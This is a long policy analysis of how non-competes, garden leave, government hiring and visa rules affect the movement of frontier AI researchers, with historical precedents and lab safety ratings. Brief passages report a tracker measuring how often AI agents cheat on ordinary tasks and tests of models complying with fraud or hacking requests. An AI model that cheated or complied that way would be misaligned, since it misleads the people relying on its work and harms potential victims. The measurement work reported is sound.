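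DeepMind's non-compete clauses and garden leave have not kept its staff from joining competitors. According to Zeki Data, 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The figures cover staff in every country and don't show how long anyone waited, so the leave may still have delayed the British ones. Some British researchers have considered moving to California to escape their clauses. A 2023 law extended California's ban on non-competes to agreements signed elsewhere, but a researcher who relied on it might still have to argue with Google about which country's law applied.

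### Where non-compete clauses are lawful

An ordinary non-compete clause also keeps a researcher from joining a competitor, but without the pay that garden leave provides, so the researcher bears the cost instead of the employer. California has banned such clauses since 1872. The economics blog Conversable Economist lists Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma as the other states that ban them almost entirely, while some states limit them to particular occupations or income levels.

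Florida moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its CHOICE Act lets employers bind people who earn more than twice the average local wage for up to four years, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed when the law took effect. Employers can use either an unpaid non-compete or paid garden leave. If the employer sues, a court must normally order the worker to comply while the case proceeds.

The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all non-competes in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

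In 2023 the British government proposed capping non-competes at three months, and in November 2025 a new government asked for views on several options, including a cap and an outright ban. The 2023 plan would not have restricted paid notice periods or garden leave, so under a similar rule DeepMind could probably keep much of its present practice by writing longer notice periods into its contracts.

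| Place | Can an employer keep a leaver from joining a rival? | Longest period | Must the employer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | None | Does not arise |
| Florida, for high earners | Yes | Four years | Only if it chooses the garden leave version |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if the restriction is reasonable | No fixed limit | No |
| Germany | Yes | Two years | Yes |

In a 2025 OECD working paper, summarized on the Conversable Economist blog, Dan Andrews and Andrea Garnero found that unenforceable non-compete clauses still reduce job moves, and that employers seem to include them simply to deter workers from leaving. Most non-competes also come with a non-disclosure agreement, and Andrews and Garnero doubt that adding the non-compete protects trade secrets any better.

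Michigan had long banned the enforcement of non-competes, but it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its antitrust law in 1985. In the best-known study of how enforcement affects inventors, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare inventors' job moves in Michigan with those in states that still did not enforce the clauses. After the repeal, moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was about 15% among inventors with firm-specific skills and 16% among those who specialized in a narrow technical field.

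The legislature did not intend the change, so it was probably not a response to something else affecting inventors. Marx and colleagues also allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy. But an 8% fall is modest, and Reinmuth and Rockall's later estimate was 31%, so the result depends heavily on the method and the laws compared. The larger effect on specialists is the most relevant finding for AI, since people who train the largest models have rare and narrow skills. Even among specialists, most moves still went ahead. Some inventors also left states that enforced the clauses, so a restraint can also send know-how elsewhere.

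### How long a leaver would have to wait

The right length for any of these restraints depends on how quickly know-how goes out of date. Suppose that what a leaver knows loses half its value to a rival every six months, because other people publish it, rediscover it or find something better. Six months is then its half-life, and

share of value left = 0.5 ^ (months of leave ÷ half-life in months)

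Six months of leave removes half the value, and twelve months removes three quarters. If the leaver's salary is $1 million a year, each six months of leave costs $500,000. That is $10,000 per percentage point of value removed in the first six months and $20,000 in the next six.

| Half-life of the know-how | Value removed by 3 months of leave | By 6 months | By 12 months | Cost per point, first 6 months | Cost per point, next 6 months |
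|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% | $6,700 | $26,700 |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% | $17,100 | $24,100 |
| 24 months | 8% | 16% | 29% | $31,400 | $37,400 |

With a half-life of three months, most of the benefit comes early, and each percentage point of value removed costs four times as much in the second half-year as in the first. With a half-life of two years, the rival still gets 71% of the value after a full year of leave. Extending leave from six months to twelve removes the most additional value when the half-life is about six months.

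Nobody has measured the half-life of AI know-how, and it surely differs between kinds. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months on cybersecurity, which suggests that facts about what works in training lose their value in roughly that time or less. Judgment about which experiments to try should last much longer. Suppose half of a departing employee's value lies in facts with a half-life of three months and the other half in judgment with a half-life of two years. Six months of garden leave would remove 45% of the total, and twelve months would remove 62%. After a year, judgment would make up 92% of what is left. A long leave therefore ends up mostly withholding general skill, which trade secret law is designed to leave people free to use.

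Garden leave also delays the recruit's arrival, which has some value in itself if the rival cannot find anyone else. If the rival can hire an equally good person from a third lab in the meantime, the old employer gets very little for the salary it pays during the leave.

The industry as a whole could afford to pay salaries during garden leave. If six months of leave kept about 250 people idle at any time, as in the earlier example, their salaries at $1 million each would come to $250 million a year, far less than the labs spend on chips. The labs would also lose whatever those people would have produced, including any safety research. Leave would cost much more if employers had to replace lost stock as well. For someone with one of Meta's reported four-year, $300 million offers, twelve months of full pay would cost $75 million. If the employer paid only the salary, the researcher would lose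 most of that.

### Making these tools serve safety

A company decides whom to restrain by what it could lose, which is often a poor measure of the danger to the public. According to Beck Reed Riden, the secrets xAI claimed in its suit against OpenAI included Grok's source code and training processes, but also data center cabling and cooling, suppliers' prices, and methods for tuning its model to be safe. A rival that learned the suppliers' prices would endanger nobody, and learning better safety methods would probably make its own models less dangerous. An employer can also waive garden leave whenever that suits it, and if it enforces the leave, nothing obliges it to spend the time it gains on safety.

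A restraint meant for safety would cover different know-how from a commercial one. It might name only a few topics, such as methods that make a model much better at attacking computer systems or at automating AI research. A researcher could then join a rival at once if she avoided those topics for a few months. Compliance would be hard to check, because outsiders can see where someone works but not what she discusses with colleagues. Full garden leave is much easier to verify, so it may be worth keeping for the small group who have led the largest training runs, with the narrower restriction for everyone else.

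The employer should have to pay in either case. A lab that can bind people without paying them has an incentive to bind all of them, as Florida's law would allow for higher earners. Having to pay a full salary for each idle month would make the lab consider more carefully whose know-how justifies the expense. Six months looks like a sensible maximum on the figures above, because a second six months achieves less at every half-life in the table. The limit should be shorter if AI speeds up research and know-how goes out of date faster.

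The hardest part to write is an exemption for people who leave because they think their lab is careless. Basing it on motive would encourage everyone to claim that motive and give employers a reason to dispute it. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A court could easily take longer than the six months of leave to settle a dispute over motive.

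A simpler rule would automatically lift the restraint for anyone who joins a government, a safety nonprofit or another lab's safety team. That would not help someone who wants to leave a careless lab and train models at a more careful one. Her restraint could lapse unless her employer persuaded an independent official within a week or two that her safety concern was not genuine.

Trade secret law already contains a narrow exemption of this kind. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who reveals a secret to warn the public about a danger that breaks no law.

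DeepMind could write most of this design into its British contracts now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta probably could not impose it in California, where a court would probably treat even a paid bar on joining a rival as a void non-compete. If DeepMind adopted it alone, it would pay to slow the spread of its own know-how while researchers at the other three labs could still take theirs anywhere. Covering all four labs would require California's legislature to reverse a policy the state has kept for more than 150 years.

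## Hiring frontier researchers into government

A government can also try to draw researchers away from the labs by offering them other jobs. This works in California and needs no agreement between rivals. Some people who favor a public talent pool want to take researchers out of the race, while others want the state to have staff who understand frontier models well enough to oversee the labs. Under the most ambitious plans, a public laboratory would build such models itself.

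A government would need to hire different people for each goal. To slow the labs, it would have to hire many of the people who train their strongest models. To oversee them, it would need perhaps a few hundred people who can test models and find their weaknesses. To run a public laboratory, it would need whole teams and enough chips to keep up with the companies.

### What governments employ now

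Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after their release, is one of the largest public employers of frontier AI researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says its budget is £66 million a year. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. A research post advertised in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offered that maximum, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230.

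The institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. But it cannot regulate anyone, and the labs do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. Hiring someone from a lab is one of the few ways the British government can learn how this is done, and it brings that knowledge to an overseer instead of a competitor.

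The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million this year and its staff at less than a third of the British institute's, which implies about 30 people. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend).

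This expertise has had little influence. According to Transformer, the center was only peripherally involved when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and neither the labs nor other agencies are legally required to listen to it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, closer to where decisions are made, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

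IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the center would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million to do all of them. It assumes a typical salary of $195,200, almost exactly the British ceiling, and a full cost of about $350,000 per technical employee. IFP says senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal federal cap.

Other public programs employ more people but compete less directly with AI companies for staff. The US Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have about 40,000 staff. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, links their supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are partners in it, so it acts more as a customer of AI companies than as a competitor for their researchers.

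The US Tech Force, announced a month later, planned to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 each. Most would be early in their careers, and partner companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. The program would bring skills into government but recruit few people important to frontier labs.

The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, not all of them technical. Unlike the British and American bodies, it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, and can demand information from developers of general-purpose models. It therefore needs enough people who can judge what the developers send.

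### How the West paid Soviet weapons scientists

The closest precedent for paying experts to stay away from dangerous work began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked at its weapons institutes, and many lost much of their pay or their government-supported work. Western governments feared that some would sell their expertise to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

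In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a similar center in Kyiv followed. Both paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, such as developing cancer drugs and making nuclear reactors safer. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes how the centers worked. Scientists proposed projects through their institutes, and their own government had to approve them. American officials and outside scientists then checked each project's scientific merit and whether it could help anyone build weapons. Senior weapons scientists were supposed to make up at least half of each team.

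The centers paid these senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax free, straight into their bank accounts. The average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. By March 2001 governments and companies had put $328.5 million into projects, about half of it from the United States.

In 2000 about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the total, worked on projects funded by the United States. Three quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on that work, and under the agreements auditors could not check what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defense ministry never submitted a proposal, so their scientists did not take part in the program.

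Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether such grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 25% of those without a Western grant were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 12% of those with one. Scientists who had received Western grants were also less willing than those with only Russian grants.

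If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the minds of 13 scientists in every 100. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance in a sample of 600, but the grants may not explain all of it. Scientists who win Western grants probably already had better prospects at home and more contacts in the West. The survey also asked what people would consider doing, not what they did.

Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who caused the most concern. The American program that the survey was meant to evaluate also funded it. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since two equal groups at 12% and 25% would average 18.5%, but the lecture gave 21% for the whole sample. In the journal article that followed, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) judged the programs a success overall but warned that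 one fifth of the scientists would still consider such a move.

A private program provides better evidence that grants change what scientists do. The financier George Soros gave grants to over 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the USSR collapsed, using a formula to decide who was eligible. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) estimates the grants' effects by comparing scientists just above and just below the formula's cutoff, who should otherwise be much alike. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. The results do not show whether any of them would otherwise have worked on weapons abroad.

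The US Energy Department's sister program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, had more serious problems. The department said it had supported over 16,770 scientists. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 of them and found that more than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. About 972 had been born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed to the Soviet programs. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so a program meant to reduce the danger from old weapons experts was helping to sustain the institutes.

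The department also said it had created 2,790 lasting private jobs, but it relied on good-faith reports from companies and institutes. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs, but officials there could account for only 160, most of them part-time. The department had no plan for ending the program, although a senior Russian official told GAO that the country's scientists no longer posed a risk.

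According to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, which summarizes an earlier GAO review, some of the paid scientists continued to help weapons programs in Russia and other countries. Know-how could also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe Russian institutions training foreign specialists in Russia, including Iranian students in St. Petersburg. The Russian government closed the students' program in 1998.

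The Soviet programs offered about five times the average local wage to people whose employers could barely pay them. A government trying to hire a researcher from OpenAI today would offer perhaps a fifth of her current pay, and OpenAI could raise that pay to keep her. The precedent would fit AI better if the labs ran out of money and laid off many researchers at once. Governments might then quite cheaply keep many of them from going to less careful employers.

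### What it would cost to hire 5% of the researchers

Hiring 5% of the 20,900 people in Zeki Data's count, or 1,045 people, would cost a government about $1.05 billion a year at $1 million each. That is around 70 times the American center's current funding.

A lab that lost 5% of its staff to government would quickly return to its previous size. This would take about two and a half months at Google DeepMind's growth rate of 27% a year, and less than a month at OpenAI's rate of 97%. The lab would still be smaller than if nobody had left, unless it hired faster, which it could do with the salaries it no longer paid.

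If losing 5% of the staff slowed research by the full 5%, progress that would have taken 18 months would take about 19. The government would have spent about $1.65 billion to delay it by one month. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the labs would keep their chips and much of what the departing researchers knew. Some of the 1,045 researchers would have left the labs anyway. If a quarter would have left, the government would be paying $1.33 million a year for each researcher who would otherwise have stayed.

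Hiring only the people who matter most would be more effective, but they earn far more. David Luan estimates that there are fewer than 150 of them, which gives an idea of the cost.

| Whom the government hires | Number | Yearly cost per person | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Zeki's count, at IFP's estimate of full cost | 1,045 | $350,000 | $366 million |
| 5% of Zeki's count, at $1 million | 1,045 | $1 million | $1.05 billion |
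| The people in Luan's estimate, at $10 million | 150 | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| The same people, at Meta's highest reported offers | 150 | $75 million | $11.3 billion |

Even $11.3 billion might not be enough, because the labs could raise their offers in response. Each counteroffer would raise the cost of hiring the next researcher, so public money would intensify the competition the program was meant to reduce. The program could also attract newcomers, because more people would want to learn to train frontier models if a government were known to pay people well to stop. American money similarly helped Russian institutes recruit young people.

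### Who would come, and how long they would stay

Some capable people join government despite the low pay. According to The New York Times, many of the British institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". They get early access to models from several competing labs, which no single company could offer. Irving gives another motive in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought coordination was important and too few people were working on it.

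But the best-known recruits come mainly from the safety side of the labs. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, including DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and Christiano worked on alignment. Their backgrounds suit them well to oversight, but hiring such people to slow the race could backfire, because the labs would lose safety staff and keep the people who make models more capable.

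Recruits may also give up more in equity than in salary. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution, a stake worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about $22 million. A researcher who had to sell her shares before a stock market listing would face the same kind of loss, which no realistic government salary would cover.

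Security clearance rules exclude some researchers who would accept government pay. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, some of which need no vetting. For jobs that need the usual clearances, applicants generally must have lived in Britain for at least two years, and the highest level usually requires ten. Several generations of models would be released before a researcher arriving from San Francisco could do such work. American rules are stricter. Most federal civil service jobs and nearly all clearances are open only to citizens, and many of the labs' researchers are foreign.

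Researchers who join may not stay long. By November 2026 the British institute listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. It has also changed directors twice in about a year. Adam Beaumont, from Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced Oliver Ilott (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*), and Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

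Politics adds to the instability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American center. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A new British government abolished the institute's parent department that summer. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

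There are no good figures on how many public-sector AI staff move to the AI labs, but at least some senior people do. Matt Clifford, who designed Britain's AI strategy, resigned as chair of a public research agency in September 2026 because of his new role at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

Short stays in government harm oversight less than they harm an attempt to draw researchers away from the labs, because a tester can do useful work within months. But they also create a new way for know-how to pass between companies, since someone who has tested unreleased models from several companies and then joins one of them knows a good deal about the others' weaknesses. A government could reduce that risk by putting such staff on paid garden leave for a few months before they start at a lab.

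### Whether a public laboratory would join the race

Proposals for a public AI laboratory are often modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund together. These plans differ widely. In 2023, shortly before he joined the British government, Hogarth suggested that governments confine research on superhuman AI to an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and ban it everywhere else. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has applied the comparison to large shared computing centers where European researchers and companies could train models.

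Hogarth's version would end the race through a legal ban, which would matter more than the jobs. Without a ban, the laboratory would have to compete with companies for staff. CERN has never had to do this on the same scale, because no company builds particle colliders for profit. CERN also publishes its results. If a frontier laboratory did the same, every rival would get its methods, but if it kept them secret, it would lose much of what attracts scientists to CERN.

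The larger worry is that a public laboratory would become one more competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can leave society better off, but only in some circumstances. In their model, a public project that puts safety first can lead private rivals to be more careful. Switzerland is now pursuing something similar, according to UChicago Harris.

The result depends on the public project remaining cautious when others pull ahead. If it sped up whenever they did, it would become another racing lab, and more racing labs raise the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. The current American government would find it hard to promise caution. Its AI Action Plan, as IFP describes it, aims to maintain American dominance in AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes "U.S. dominance of international SI standards"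 among the center's goals. A national laboratory founded with those aims would face heavy pressure to speed up as soon as a Chinese model took the lead.

A small country, or a group of countries, could make a more believable promise to be cautious. The founders of such a laboratory could write the promise into law, for instance by forbidding it to train a stronger model until independent testers had approved the last one. Private labs would then have to judge whether a later government would keep that law once the laboratory fell behind. A laboratory with no chance of reaching the frontier would also give OpenAI or Anthropic little reason to change its plans, and getting near the frontier would take enormous computing power and many of the few people the private labs already employ.

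## Finding where blocked researchers would go

No restraint covers every employer, so a researcher who cannot take one job may take another. Whether the restraint makes AI safer depends partly on who hires the researcher instead.

| Where the researcher goes | What happens to the know-how | Who is likely to choose this |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the current lab | It stays there, apart from what leaks through papers and job interviews | People with little to gain from moving |
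| A lab outside the pact | It reaches a competitor anyway, though a different one | Anyone whom a rich outsider wants |
| A start-up | It reaches a new company, which may be short of chips | Senior researchers with investors behind them |
| An open-weight developer | Anyone can download the models it helps to build | Researchers who want their work to be public |
| Another country | It passes beyond the reach of domestic rules | Foreign staff, and people whose contracts have no force abroad |
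| Leaves the field | It goes out of date unused, along with any safety expertise | People who can afford to stop |

These options overlap. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, a start-up that set out to build open-weight models. Nolan reports that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three other well-known researchers to launch Discovery Loop. No restraint pushed any of them out, but their departures show how easily a senior person can leave without joining a rival lab. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki Data, told Nolan that people who start companies bring some of their friends with them.

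### Inventors who left Michigan

After Michigan accidentally made non-compete clauses enforceable in 1985, some of its inventors left for states that did not enforce them. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, tracked these moves through patents, counting a move when two successive patents by the same inventor showed a new employer in a new state. They compared Michigan inventors with similar ones in ten states, including California, that refused to enforce the clauses throughout the period. The sample contained 23,351 patents from 1975 to 1996, all by inventors active before the law changed.

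The share of Michigan patents showing a move to a non-enforcing state rose from 0.24% before the change to 0.32% afterwards, while in the comparison states it fell from 0.20% to 0.13%. Relative to those states, Michigan inventors became twice as likely to make such a move. The absolute effect was small, about 15 extra moves per 10,000 patents.

Michigan's economy was weak in the 1980s, but a general exodus would not explain why moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes became less common. Marx and colleagues also found no similar effect in Ohio, whose economy was declining too, or among inventors who changed states without changing employers.

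The relative increase in departures was 187% among inventors whose earlier patents had above-average citations, against 46% for the rest. Part of that gap came from an unexplained fall in moves out of California and Connecticut, and without those two states the increases were 76% and 25%. Inventors with many past collaborators also left at a higher rate than those with few. A restraint may therefore fail to keep the researchers who matter most, even if nearly everyone else stays.

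Marx and colleagues also describe a New York engineer who accepted a job with a competitor of his old employer. When the old employer threatened to sue, the competitor moved the job to its California office. A large AI lab could do the same for the British researchers at DeepMind who have considered moving to California, although no one has published how many have gone.

The Michigan study cannot show how many AI researchers would leave the United States to escape an American restraint. Changing countries is harder than changing states, since it may require a visa and a new language. But a lab's offer of $75 million a year can make the move very attractive.

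### Where top researchers work now

The number of good jobs outside the United States is growing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) compared where leading AI researchers worked in 2022 and 2025. China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, and the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

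"Top" here means having a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and the study examined more than 10,000 of those authors. This group is broad and includes many academics, but it leaves out people at frontier labs whose employers no longer let them publish their best work. DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have contributed to Peking University replacing Google as the leading institution between the two years.

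Two changes explain China's gain. A larger share of the authors had a Chinese undergraduate degree (57% in 2025, up from 46%), and a larger share of those Chinese-educated authors worked in China (69%, up from 57%).

Chinese-educated authors who stayed in China rose from 26% of all authors in 2022 to 39% in 2025. About half of the rise came from an increase in the share of authors educated in China, and about half from a larger share of them staying. If 57% had still stayed in 2025, the figure would have been 32%.

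Researchers leaving American labs did not cause the fall in the American share, since the United States still gained 2,145 researchers on balance, while China lost 1,729. For every American-educated researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-educated ones worked in the United States. But those Chinese-educated researchers could plausibly find work in China. If a restraint kept them from changing jobs within the United States, some would probably find a Chinese offer more tempting, and those who accepted would take American know-how with them.

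### How governments limit movement

The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China. China's AI industry has more jobs for them, and visa rules have made it harder for them to come to the United States, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. One rule, from June 2020, suspends entry for certain Chinese students and researchers.

A visa limit works like a restraint on movement into American labs, and it displaces researchers on a large scale. If the sample is typical of all 25,677 authors, about 1,750 more of them worked in China in 2025 than would have if they had stayed at the 2022 rate. Carnegie does not estimate how many stayed because of visas. Even if only a quarter did, the United States turned away more than 400 capable researchers who now work in its main rival's AI industry.

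Most of these people had not worked at American labs, so when they went home, the United States lost their talent but not its know-how. With limits on researchers already inside a frontier lab, the country risks losing both talent and know-how.

The deemed export rule applies to foreign staff already in the country, but it exempts permanent residents and published information. If the government extended it to methods for training frontier models, labs would have to get licenses for many of their staff or keep them away from the most sensitive work. That would slow the spread of know-how within labs, but a researcher who could no longer do her job would have a strong reason to return to her home country.

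American law has also restricted where citizens may work. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. The rule did not cover the training of commercial AI models. A similar rule for frontier AI researchers would bar Americans from working for foreign labs, but it could not bind a Chinese citizen who had already returned to China.

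China limits travel in the other direction. According to press reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for American labs to recruit these people or learn from them at conferences. They don't stop recipes from moving between Chinese companies, as happened when Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance.

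Limits on moves abroad best fit the safety argument in one respect, because they target destinations that domestic rules don't cover. But they also restrict personal freedom more than any contract does, and researchers who expect to lose the right to leave may decide not to come.

### How to tell whether a developer is less careful

Here, one developer counts as less careful than another if the same researcher would do more harm working there. That depends partly on what tests the developer runs before release, whether anyone inside can halt a release, how well it guards its models, and whether it publishes the weights. Publishing matters because a lab can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

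The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026.

| Developer | Grade | Score (highest possible 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
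| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The experts relied mainly on public documents, and xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. A low grade may therefore partly reflect secrecy. The index also does not measure how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

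Ratings based only on written promises give a similar result at the top but a different order below it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Earlier in 2025, their organization, SaferAI, had scored Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. By those scores, moving from DeepMind to xAI makes little difference, but the Future of Life Institute gives DeepMind a C and xAI an F.

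Other raters test the models instead of assessing policies. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of scenarios, but Gray Swan's figure for the newer Gemini 4 Neon is 8%. Because two models from the same developer can differ this much, one test result is a poor guide to how careful a company is.

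*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests, but their developers vary widely. The testing company Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, such as for help with fraud or hacking, and ran each request five times in a sealed environment. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied in 8.4%, and M3.1 Flash, from MiniMax, also Chinese, in 44.2%. A rule that treated all open-weight developers as equally careless would be wrong about some of them, although anyone with the weights can retrain a model to comply.

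Raters even disagree about what makes a model safe. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards a model for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. A model that refused everything would score very well on Arena's test but not on this index.

The policy ratings are more useful for judging displacement, because a researcher who joins a company works on models it has not yet released. But their coverage is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute does not grade Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Thinking Machines, and a start-up that has published nothing has no record to grade. The evidence is enough to place Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google DeepMind roughly ahead of the rest, but not to make fine distinctions within either group.

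### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic matters most here because it gains more researchers than any other lab. If it is the most careful frontier lab, a restraint would stop many researchers from moving to a more careful lab.

The ratings support that view. Anthropic led five of the six areas in the Future of Life Institute's index, and reviewers credited its transparency, technical research and comparatively detailed safety policy. OpenAI led the sixth area, risk assessment.

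On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, led the effort. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

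Some signatories have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Others are harder to dismiss on that ground, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute whose index ranks Anthropic first.

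Tegmark's signature is less contradictory than it looks, because outside experts set the grades and Anthropic's C+ was the best of a low set. Anthropic received a D+ on existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. The index also confirms part of the accusation by listing Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

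Someone assessing a restraint has to compare Anthropic with the lab where the researcher would otherwise work. Most of the evidence favors Anthropic slightly over OpenAI and DeepMind and clearly over Meta and xAI. But Anthropic is also one of the fastest developers, and the main objection in the statement is to speed. A researcher who moves there from DeepMind may work under better safety practices while helping the leading lab go faster. Whether that is a gain depends on whether one worries more about how labs develop AI or how quickly they do it.

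If the signatories are right about Anthropic's image, researchers who choose the company for its safety record would be relying on bad information. Their preference would then be weak evidence that the moves make anyone safer.

### How much displacement a restraint can tolerate

A simple calculation shows when displacement cancels the benefit. Count the harm that one blocked move prevents as 1. Suppose that a share p of blocked researchers goes to a careless developer instead, that each of those moves does k times as much harm, and that everyone else stays put. Then

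net benefit per blocked researcher = 1 − k × p

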